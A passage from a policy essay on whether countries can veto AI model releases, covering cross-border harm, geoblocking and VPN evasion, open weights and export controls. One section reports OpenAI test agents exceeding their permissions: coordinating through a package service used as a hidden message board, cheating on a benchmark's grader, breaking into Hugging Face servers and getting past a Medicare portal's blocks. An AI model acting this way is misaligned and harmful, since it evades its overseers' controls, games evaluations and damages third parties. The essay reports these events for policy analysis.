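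Sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, fit this class less well. An Australian refusal could keep a model from a victim's classmates or former partner, but someone abroad could still use it to make the same image and post it where people in Australia would see it.

A home country could prevent such harm everywhere by forbidding exports as well as domestic release. Other countries might object that they can judge the risk for themselves, as critics of the American ban on exporting unapproved drugs argued.

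### Harm that crosses borders

In November 2025, a large phishing campaign allegedly impersonated Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare payments and public health insurance. The AI Incident Database describes the campaign as "purportedly" AI-enhanced, so AI's role is uncertain. Even if the senders used AI, an Australian refusal would have helped only if they were in Australia and could not get a suitable model elsewhere.

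A host country's refusal protects it even less against biological weapons. The attacker may live where the model is on sale, and an infectious disease can reach the refusing country as easily as any other. Large-scale harm of this kind is a major reason for proposing a veto, but it is also the kind a host country is least able to keep out.

A home country can do more, because its refusal can keep the model from attackers everywhere, but it cannot stop foreign developers from releasing a similar one. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI predicted that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon match the hacking abilities its own had just shown.

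Controls on how people use a model after training have similar gaps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods of monitoring and verifying use and enforcing limits on it. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Retraining an open-weight model can also remove its built-in safeguards. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the methods, agreed exactly on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

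### Harm from models still in testing

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. In many of the training environments, the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another, but they could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the test computers. Agents learned to use it as a message board by leaving files for other agents to read, and later to make it send requests to the internet for them. By 4 July their activity had taken the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, although the staff in charge did not yet understand what the message board meant.

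The test that led to the break-in, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some agents began to look for solutions on other companies' systems. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Over the following days agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

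Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a coordinated hack lasting several days. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, but the outside investigators' account agrees with the company's on the main events.

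The model behind most of the break-in was for internal use only, so no government had a release to refuse. The tests also ran without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. When the company later reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT, attempts to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A regulator that reviewed only the public product would have examined a much safer setup than the one that caused the harm.

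Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of its kind. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent found a way around the blocks and opened both public and non-public files. He said investigators did not believe it had reached any personal information.

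Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct the response. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and it used an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He also said the company should have told those affected much sooner.

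The early accounts were more reassuring than the later ones. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its 28 September statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had called the agents' visits to three other government bodies' websites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had found an exposed access key at one of them, the Victorian Department of Health, and used it to query a reporting system. Australia relied for much of its information on OpenAI, which was still working out what had happened.

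No Australian decision about release could have prevented the Medicare breach. OpenAI was not offering the model to Australians or to anyone else, and the agent reached the portal over the internet. An American refusal limited to release would not have prevented the breach either. The United States would have needed power over training and testing, and would have had to use it to protect another country's website. Australia depended on a foreign government's decision, as Denmark had over the nuclear plant at Barsebäck.

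Australia could still act after the event. Its cybercrime law prohibits computer intrusions, and a government taskforce began to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether it was adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal*. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that companies wanting to operate in Australia should have to follow its rules and report regularly on their evaluations. A host country could influence testing abroad this way, because the developer would want to keep selling its released products there. Ansari cites a legal analysis that reads the EU AI Act as covering most AI systems that companies use only internally.

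Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, confirmed that models had escaped test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it had found in internal tests. The cancellation protected the public from the finished product but could not undo anything the model had done during testing.

### Protection that adds up and protection with a weakest link

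In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several ways in which individual efforts combine to protect a group. In the simplest case the efforts add up, so everyone's contribution helps. In another, the group is only as safe as its least careful member. His example was an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in where the wall is lowest, however high the other owners build.

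When a model harms its users and the people around them, each country that refuses it protects its own people. For example, if three of five equally large countries refuse a model that gives dangerous medical advice, three-fifths of their combined population is protected. If the harm crosses borders, one country's approval can expose the other four even when they all refuse.

Suppose a developer could release a dangerous model from any of five countries, and each country would independently stop the release with probability 0.9. The probability that all five stop it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one country lets the model out is about 41%. With ten such countries, the probability that all of them stop it falls to about 0.35.

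The benefit also depends on which country improves. If four countries would each stop the release with probability 0.99 and the fifth with probability 0.5, all five stop it with probability 0.48. Making the four careful countries perfect would raise this only to 0.5, while bringing the fifth up to 0.9 would raise it to 0.86.

The figure of 0.59 depends on the assumption that the five decisions are unrelated. With a success rate of 0.9 in each country, the probability that all five regulators refuse must lie between 0.5, if their mistakes never coincide, and 0.9, if they use the same tests and reasoning and so approve or refuse together. Sharing tests could make every regulator wrong at once, but for harm that crosses borders, five mistaken approvals may be little worse than one.

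Governments also react to one another, so the 0.9 probability of refusal can change. A country that sees its neighbours refuse may approve the model to attract the developer, who is likely to try the most lenient country first. One country's refusal can also make others more likely to refuse. If the first country publishes its reasons, and this raises each of the other four countries' probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.97, the probability that all five refuse rises from 0.59 to about 0.80.

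Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people should be least inclined to leave protection to others when the weakest link sets everyone's protection, since nobody else can make up for their neglect. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments, although the players were not governments competing for companies. A government that expects every other country to refuse a model has a strong reason to refuse it too. If it expects even one to approve the model, refusing may do little about the danger from abroad, and its own residents go without the model.

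### What a refusal still achieves

A refusal can be worth making even when another country will approve the model, because it still removes the local harm and delays harm from abroad until the model, or one like it, becomes available elsewhere. How long the delay lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up.

Defenders can use the delay to repair weak systems. After the breach of the old Medicare portal, the responsible minister asked for its data to move to a better-protected government site. Some repairs help many organisations at once. One of the flaws OpenAI's agents had exploited was in JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI reported it, and a fix from JFrog can protect every customer that installs it. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection "best-shot", because the single best effort serves everyone. The 1989 experiments found that people were most likely to leave the work to others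 in such cases. Governments may therefore do too little to find flaws during a delay unless they agree who will look for them.

Refusals also cost the developer revenue, and the losses from several countries' refusals add up even when the refusals together give no extra protection. Suppose three countries each account for 5% of a developer's revenue from a model, and the safety work they want would cost 12% of that revenue. If only one country demands the work, its refusal would cost the developer less than the work, so on financial grounds alone the developer would accept the refusal. If all three demand it, their refusals would cost 15%, and the developer does better to comply. The safety work may then also protect people in countries that demanded nothing.

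Finally, a refusal can inform other states. A regulator that can block a release can insist on seeing the evidence first, and if it publishes its reasons, other governments learn about dangers they may not be able to test for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, depends on developers to submit models voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model.

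Australia learned about the danger from a breach involving Medicare. On 21 September, two days after the prime minister's office heard about the breach, Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call to control frontier models. The Straits Times reports that the government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining.

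## Serving a refused model from abroad

A developer can serve people in a country without an office there, because hosted access works from any data centre with an internet connection. A host country that refuses a model must therefore stop its residents from reaching servers it does not control. It can put pressure on the developer, the companies that connect users to the developer, or both.

### Ways to keep a foreign service out

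A regulator usually starts with an order to the provider. EU privacy law applies to a company anywhere in the world if it offers services to people in the Union, so an Italian authority can give orders to a company in California or Hangzhou. Whether the company obeys depends largely on what it would lose by ignoring them.

A provider that obeys will usually use geoblocking, refusing service to users who appear to be in a given country. It can normally tell the country from a user's IP address, the numerical address of their internet connection. Some users get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes their traffic through a server elsewhere, so that the provider sees that server's address. Some developers also use geoblocking by choice, to withhold models from Europe.

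Providers can also check phone numbers, identity documents or, if they charge for the service, payment cards. These checks are harder to evade than location checks, although some people use accounts opened by someone abroad.

If the provider won't cooperate, the government can turn to companies within its reach. Apple and Google run the main app stores and do business in most countries. In June 2025 Germany asked both to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app, according to The News International's *DeepSeek under 'threat', faces growing scrutiny from government regulators*. Removal stops new installations, but the app keeps working on phones that already have it, and the website is unaffected.

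A government can also order internet providers to block traffic to the service. This does not require the developer's cooperation, but users can get around it with a VPN too, because the internet provider can see only a connection to the VPN. Network blocks also work badly against a chatbot built into a larger service, such as a social network. Internet providers cannot normally read encrypted traffic, so they would have to block the whole social network to block the chatbot.

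### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI geoblocked Italian users, then restored access in late April after it had responded to the authority's concerns. Because the whole country lost the service overnight, economists could compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had it.

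Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They recorded whether each user produced anything each day from Monday to Thursday in the week before Italy's block and the week after. They subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that without the block Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as the others.

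On an average day, about 23% of users produced something. Italy's block on ChatGPT raised that by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. But Italians closed fewer issues, the bugs and requests reported on a project. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down.

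An earlier version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much larger effect, a fall of around 50% in Italian developers' output in the first two business days. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The broader measures of output showed no significant change, and the 2024 paper replaced this version.

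Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for longer, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. They found that the block reduced productivity by 6.4%, and by about 15% among the newest quarter of users. This contradicts the other study's finding about beginners, so the effect on them is unsettled. The longer period does not explain the difference, because Bonabi and colleagues got similar overall results for the first week of the block alone.

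The better evidence on evasion comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky, who compared Italy with an estimate, based on other EU countries, of what would have happened without the block. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on an index of search interest on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points above the estimate over the week. Tor is a network that hides a user's location by relaying traffic through other computers. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while use of the ordinary ones barely changed.

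These numbers show that people looked for ways round the block, but not how many succeeded, because Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. Some programmers had less need to evade the block because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so most evasion may have been on personal devices.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs did not distort their results much, since few people would have adopted one in the first week. The search data make that doubtful, because interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. But evasion would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. If the 6.4% fall is real, the block kept many programmers from using ChatGPT, even though they are better placed than most people to get round it.

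### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, within weeks of the app's worldwide release. According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January for information about its use of personal data. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that EU privacy law did not apply to it.

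On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app was no longer in either store. But the website still worked, and existing users could log in. The authority concluded that DeepSeek was clearly offering its service to people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. Among other things, it objected that DeepSeek stored data in China, published its privacy policy only in English and had no representative in the EU. It also warned of fines and criminal penalties.

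DeepSeek kept its website open to users in Italy while the country's competition authority, AGCM (2025), investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. According to AGCM's decision of 16 December 2025, the web version had been accessible from Italy since November 2023, and DeepSeek has no offices outside China. AGCM officials had tried the chatbot six days before the decision.

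The company cooperated with the competition authority and promised warnings in Italian, a full Italian translation of its terms of use and work to reduce false answers. It also agreed to show the Italian terms by default to users with Italian IP addresses, which AGCM called the first national customisation of the site anywhere. The company could use the same IP check to refuse service to those users.

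Unlike ChatGPT, DeepSeek's app did not return to Italy. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek e allucinazioni* reported that the phone apps were still unavailable there when the competition case closed. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* states that the service came back after DeepSeek made commitments on data protection, but AGCM's decision does not mention this. Even a complete block of DeepSeek's site would not have covered copies of its models run by other companies.

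### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and people can use it through his social network, X. In January 2026 users were making sexual images of real women and children with it by typing simple requests. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later, making them the first two countries to block it, according to LBC's *Malaysia and Indonesia become first countries to block Grok*. The Philippines soon blocked it too.

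Asia Financial's *Indonesia, Malaysia Restrict Musk's X Over Obscene AI Images* reports that Malaysia's communications regulator restricted Grok after sending notices to X and xAI earlier that month, demanding effective safeguards. The companies' answers relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The regulator called this insufficient and said that Grok would stay restricted until the safeguards were in place.

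Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February after a 22-day suspension. Malaysia had already restored access, and both countries had received promises from X. The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision* reports that X gave Indonesia a written commitment and said it had restricted some features. Officials said they would test these claims and suspend Grok again if they found further violations. Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI also told the Philippines it would modify Grok for the local market, including the "total exclusion of pornographic content".

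The blocks probably won these national promises, but other changes had different causes. xAI had limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers two days before Indonesia acted, when politicians and regulators in several countries were protesting. Nobody appears to have measured how many Indonesians or Malaysians kept using Grok, as Kreitmeir and Raschky tried to do for Italy. A promise to change the product is worth more to these countries than a block that nobody could evade, provided the change covers all users, because it would also stop people abroad from making such images with Grok.

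### American models in China

American developers themselves withhold models from China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, and Chinese network filtering also blocks it. People in China still use American models, but reliable counts are scarce because users who evade a ban have good reason to hide it.

One reported case suggests that a few users who get around a provider's ban can extract a lot of data. Engadget's *China's DeepSeek AI hit by information request from Italy's data protection watchdog* relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's data for training. In autumn 2024 a group of users had apparently extracted a large amount of data through the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's security researchers reportedly believed that the group had links to DeepSeek. If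 that suspicion is correct, the ban kept out many ordinary users but failed against a well-resourced competitor.

Two studies of Chinese internet censorship, both described in a 2023 paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, also help to explain who gets around a block. Hobbs and Roberts found that when China suddenly banned Instagram, more people began using tools to evade censorship. Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen Chinese internet users access to such tools and found that access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information. Users changed what they read only when they were also encouraged to do so.

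People who lose a service they already use have a strong reason to look for a way back, while people who never had it may not bother. Fewer people should therefore get around a refusal before release than the withdrawal of a popular model. News is an imperfect comparison for AI models, since someone who ignores foreign news may still want a better coding assistant.

### How much leakage matters

Suppose a million people in a country would use a model if the government approved it, and 50,000 of them (5%) get round the refusal. If the harm comes from ordinary use, as with bad medical advice, and is proportional to the amount of use, the refusal still prevents 95% of it. The real figure may be lower, because the people who make the effort are probably the keenest users. If they would use the model four times as much as the average for the whole million, they account for 20% of its use, and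 the refusal prevents 80% of the harm, which is still a large benefit.

Leakage is more serious when one user is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose ten people in the country want the model's help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon, and each independently has a 30% chance of getting round the block. The chance that at least one gets round it is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. A determined attacker would probably have a better than 30% chance.

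An attacker who uses a VPN to reach a hosted model despite a block still has to get past the provider's filters and monitoring, and an identity check may leave a trail for the police. However, these protections depend on the provider, which may be the company that the government has just judged unsafe.

Sexual deepfakes fall between these two cases. A pupil who would make a fake picture of a classmate on impulse may give up if it takes a VPN and a foreign account, but a former partner seeking revenge may not. Blocking Grok probably prevented many casual images and fewer of the most malicious ones.

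Leakage among users also affects the country's safety more than the developer's finances. A bank or hospital is unlikely to buy a service that its government has refused, and its staff may not be allowed to use a VPN at work. The developer can therefore lose most of its revenue from a country even while many private users still get through, and that loss gives it a reason to negotiate. This pressure was weak against DeepSeek, which offered its chatbot to Italians for free and had no office in Italy.

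## Publishing the model's weights

A government that refuses to allow a hosted model can pressure the company that provides it, but published weights have no single provider to pressure. Once weights are published in one country, people in any country with an internet connection can download them.

### What the developer gives up

A developer does not know who holds copies of its published weights and cannot delete them. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them obey a court order to erase it. The remaining 100 copies are as good as the original, and anyone who has one can post it again.

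The developer also cannot monitor these copies or rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American export rule, notes that people who have the weights can more easily remove safeguards meant to keep a model from helping with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons.

Other developers can build new models from published weights. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model in June 2026 based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such derivatives make it harder to define what a refusal covers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how an American ban on Chinese models would treat one improved by an American start-up, or a derivative later hosted in Europe.

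### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025. It released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Italy's data protection authority issued its order against the company ten days later. In February South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app over privacy problems, and Australia banned it from government devices.

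These measures did not cover copies that other companies ran. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service on 29 January, the day before the Italian order, and Amazon did the same on 30 January. In February the American company Perplexity, which did not need DeepSeek's permission, published R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

Whether the copies defeated the restrictions depends on what the regulators wanted to prevent. The Italian authority was concerned about personal data. A company in Milan that ran R1 on its own computers sent no data to DeepSeek, so it avoided the problem the authority had identified. If the authority had instead objected to R1's abilities, such as helping people write malicious software, every copy would have posed the same danger.

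Microsoft and Amazon do business in most countries, so a regulator can still order them to withdraw a model from the local market. But it has little chance of finding everyone who runs a copy on a private machine. DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the smallest runs on an ordinary laptop.

### Licences, hosting sites and hardware

Some developers use the licence to keep a published model out of a particular market. Since September 2024, Meta has denied people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, the rights to its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and the EU AI Act puts duties on developers of open models too. The exclusion does not apply to people who use a product that contains the model, so an American company can build a service on Llama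 and sell it to Europeans.

A large European company will probably respect such a licence, because its lawyers will not want to defend an unlicensed product in court. Individuals face much less legal risk, and copies that other people upload may lack the location check on Meta's own page. The exclusion helps a company that wants to avoid European rules, but a regulator cannot rely on it to stop a company from reaching European users, because the developer decides whether to include it.

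Removing the file from hosting sites works only if it happens before many people have downloaded it. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, saying it had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the model soon posted it again. Microsoft acted quickly and by choice, so a government that first had to obtain an order would probably do worse. Some copies also spread through networks with no central site to close. Meta's first Llama model, shared only with approved researchers, leaked that way in March 2023.

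Hardware requirements restrict private users more. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of fast memory, far more than a home computer has. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in one server, hold about 1.1 terabytes. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $17,000 a month. That price deters a pupil who wants to make a fake picture of a classmate, but not a criminal group that expects to earn millions from hacking. Users can also shrink the model by storing each weight less precisely, though this reduces its quality somewhat.

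Limits on chip exports do little to stop someone from running one copy of a published model. In November 2026 the American government began to require licences for supplying chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The eight chips in the example are about 1% of that. Such a rule can slow the training of a new model, which takes thousands of chips, but someone who only wants to use a published one can stay well below the limit.

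### The American control on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States issued a rule that controlled the export of model weights themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, created a classification called 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume that it should refuse, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

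The rule let companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries export the weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also covered weights that a company produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology, according to the law firm King & Spalding. BIS added no new limits on hosted access, because it aimed to control where the weights were stored.

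BIS excluded open-weight models from the rule, which it described as its general practice. American export rules do not normally cover software that is already public. The rule also did not control any closed model weaker than the most advanced open one, however much computation had gone into training it, so it would have covered fewer closed models whenever someone published a better open one.

Under these exclusions, a developer might have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one customer abroad, but could have published the same file to the whole world without one. BIS justified its control on closed weights partly by the danger that stolen weights could be copied and sent anywhere instantly, which is also true of published weights. It relied on a July 2024 report by another American agency, the NTIA, which had advised the government to monitor the risks of open models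 and how far they trailed closed ones, and to consider a different approach if the evidence crossed set thresholds.

The control never took practical effect. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally rescinded it in the same November 2026 rule that set the new limits on data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives 19 November as that rule's scheduled effective date.

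### The free-speech argument

To stop publication, a government would have to act against the developer before the file went online. In the United States, the developer could then argue that the First Amendment protects its right to publish. The argument comes from lawsuits over encryption software, which American law in the early 1990s treated as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence.

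Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the program's human-readable instructions. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1996 a district judge ruled that source code is protected speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a power to forbid speech in advance. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants had no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court.

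The panel's decision did not become binding law because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing happened. In *Junger v. Daley*, later that year, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. Meanwhile, people abroad had been using PGP, an American encryption program, since it spread over the internet in 1991.

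Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers use source code to explain ideas, but nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. The Ninth Circuit panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expression. Supporters of protection can cite *Junger*, where the court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but the First Amendment still covers. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work. But even if weights count as speech, a court may allow the government to restrict what they do. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online.

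An American veto over publication would therefore have a better chance in court if the law set clear criteria, gave officials a short deadline and let the developer appeal quickly. The Senate draft already provides for such an appeal by letting companies challenge a refusal in federal court. But a judge might suspend the refusal while the case continued, and if the developer published the weights in that time, a later government victory would have little effect.

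### How much time a refusal buys

When a government prevents one developer from publishing a model's weights, the length of the delay depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, put this lag at about four months overall in May 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two Chinese models. Both figures are well below Epoch's November 2024 estimate of about a year, although the methods differ.

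If the best open model trails the best closed one by L months, and the refused model trails it by G months, the refusal delays open access to the refused model's level of ability by roughly L − G months. If L is four, refusing to let a developer publish the world's best model delays access by about four months, while refusing one that is three months behind delays it by only about one. A refusal causes no delay if an equally capable open model already exists.

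A model that scores far below the leaders on tests can be only a few months behind them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests, which is compatible with the British estimate. If the best models' abilities double every four months, a model seven months behind would have about 30% of the leader's ability, but it would reach the leader's present level in seven months.

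The lag may widen if closed developers get better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic introduced in October after it reported industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities. One stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. This account relies on Anthropic's reports and does not show how much open developers had depended on such copying or whether the new measures will work.

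A refusal before release should lengthen the lag, because competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use. This advantage disappears if the developer offers the model in another country. American limits on chips may also slow Chinese developers, who make the most popular open models. Chinese officials have also discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models. If fewer leading developers publish their weights, the gap between open and closed models could grow even if training methods for both improve at the same pace.

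Reviewing only closed models would instead shrink the public gap. A closed developer that waits 30 days for a government evaluation loses a month of its lead over open developers, who do not wait. A four-month gap would shrink to about three months. People defending banks and hospitals would have a month less to use the best closed models before attackers had an equivalent open model that nobody monitors.

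### The dispute over restricting open weights

CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House adopted a framework for voluntary pre-release review, which excludes open models for now. White House officials said they wanted both open and closed models to succeed. They were also considering restrictions on Chinese models, and The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that they preferred banning particular models to a general ban. Senator Josh Hawley had earlier proposed a measure that could have banned all Chinese open models. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on its export blacklist over distillation.

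Opponents of restrictions organised quickly. On 24 July, 25 companies, investors and foundations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) covers the campaign. The signatories accepted that open weights carry distinct risks but argued that a ban would push innovation overseas, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. They also argued that publishing weights lets researchers around the world find weaknesses and build safeguards.

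The strongest evidence that open models help defenders comes from the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Atlantic Council, the company tried to analyse the attack with hosted AI models, but they blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems. Banks and other regulated industries have similar needs. Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French developer of open models, told CNN that companies can use such models to build cyber defences suited to their own systems. However, attackers can use the same models, and the Hugging Face case does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

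Cost is another argument against restrictions. Nearly half of the founders in a survey cited by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access, partly because open models lower the cost of AI (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). According to Just Security, export controls would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

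Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, argues that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier AI because a company may not earn back its training costs if a competitor gives away a similar model. He predicts that a world dominated by open models would end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* responds that both claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models. Ball's first claim would be an economic argument for restricting open-weight models, but someone who wants more time for safety work might welcome slower investment.

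Both camps have commercial interests in the outcome. The Decoder points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and that many of the letter's supporters want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed the letter too. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, which face cheaper Chinese competitors, were reportedly lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models.

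The claim that a ban only moves innovation abroad is most convincing when foreign developers already publish models of similar ability. An American ban would then disadvantage American users and leave attackers elsewhere with the same tools. The claim is less convincing for a model several months ahead of every open one, because nobody abroad can yet supply a substitute.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* rejects a ban but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. One reason to apply this duty before publication is that a developer can afterwards correct only the copies it still controls. Khawam's (2026) *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but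 only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

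## Moving the company to another country

A developer can get around a country's refusal by publishing its model's weights, but this leaves it with little to sell. A developer that wants to keep the weights private can instead try to leave that country. How hard this is depends on what the company has to take with it.

### What a developer would have to take

| What the company needs | How it could move | What can hold it back |
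|---|---|---|
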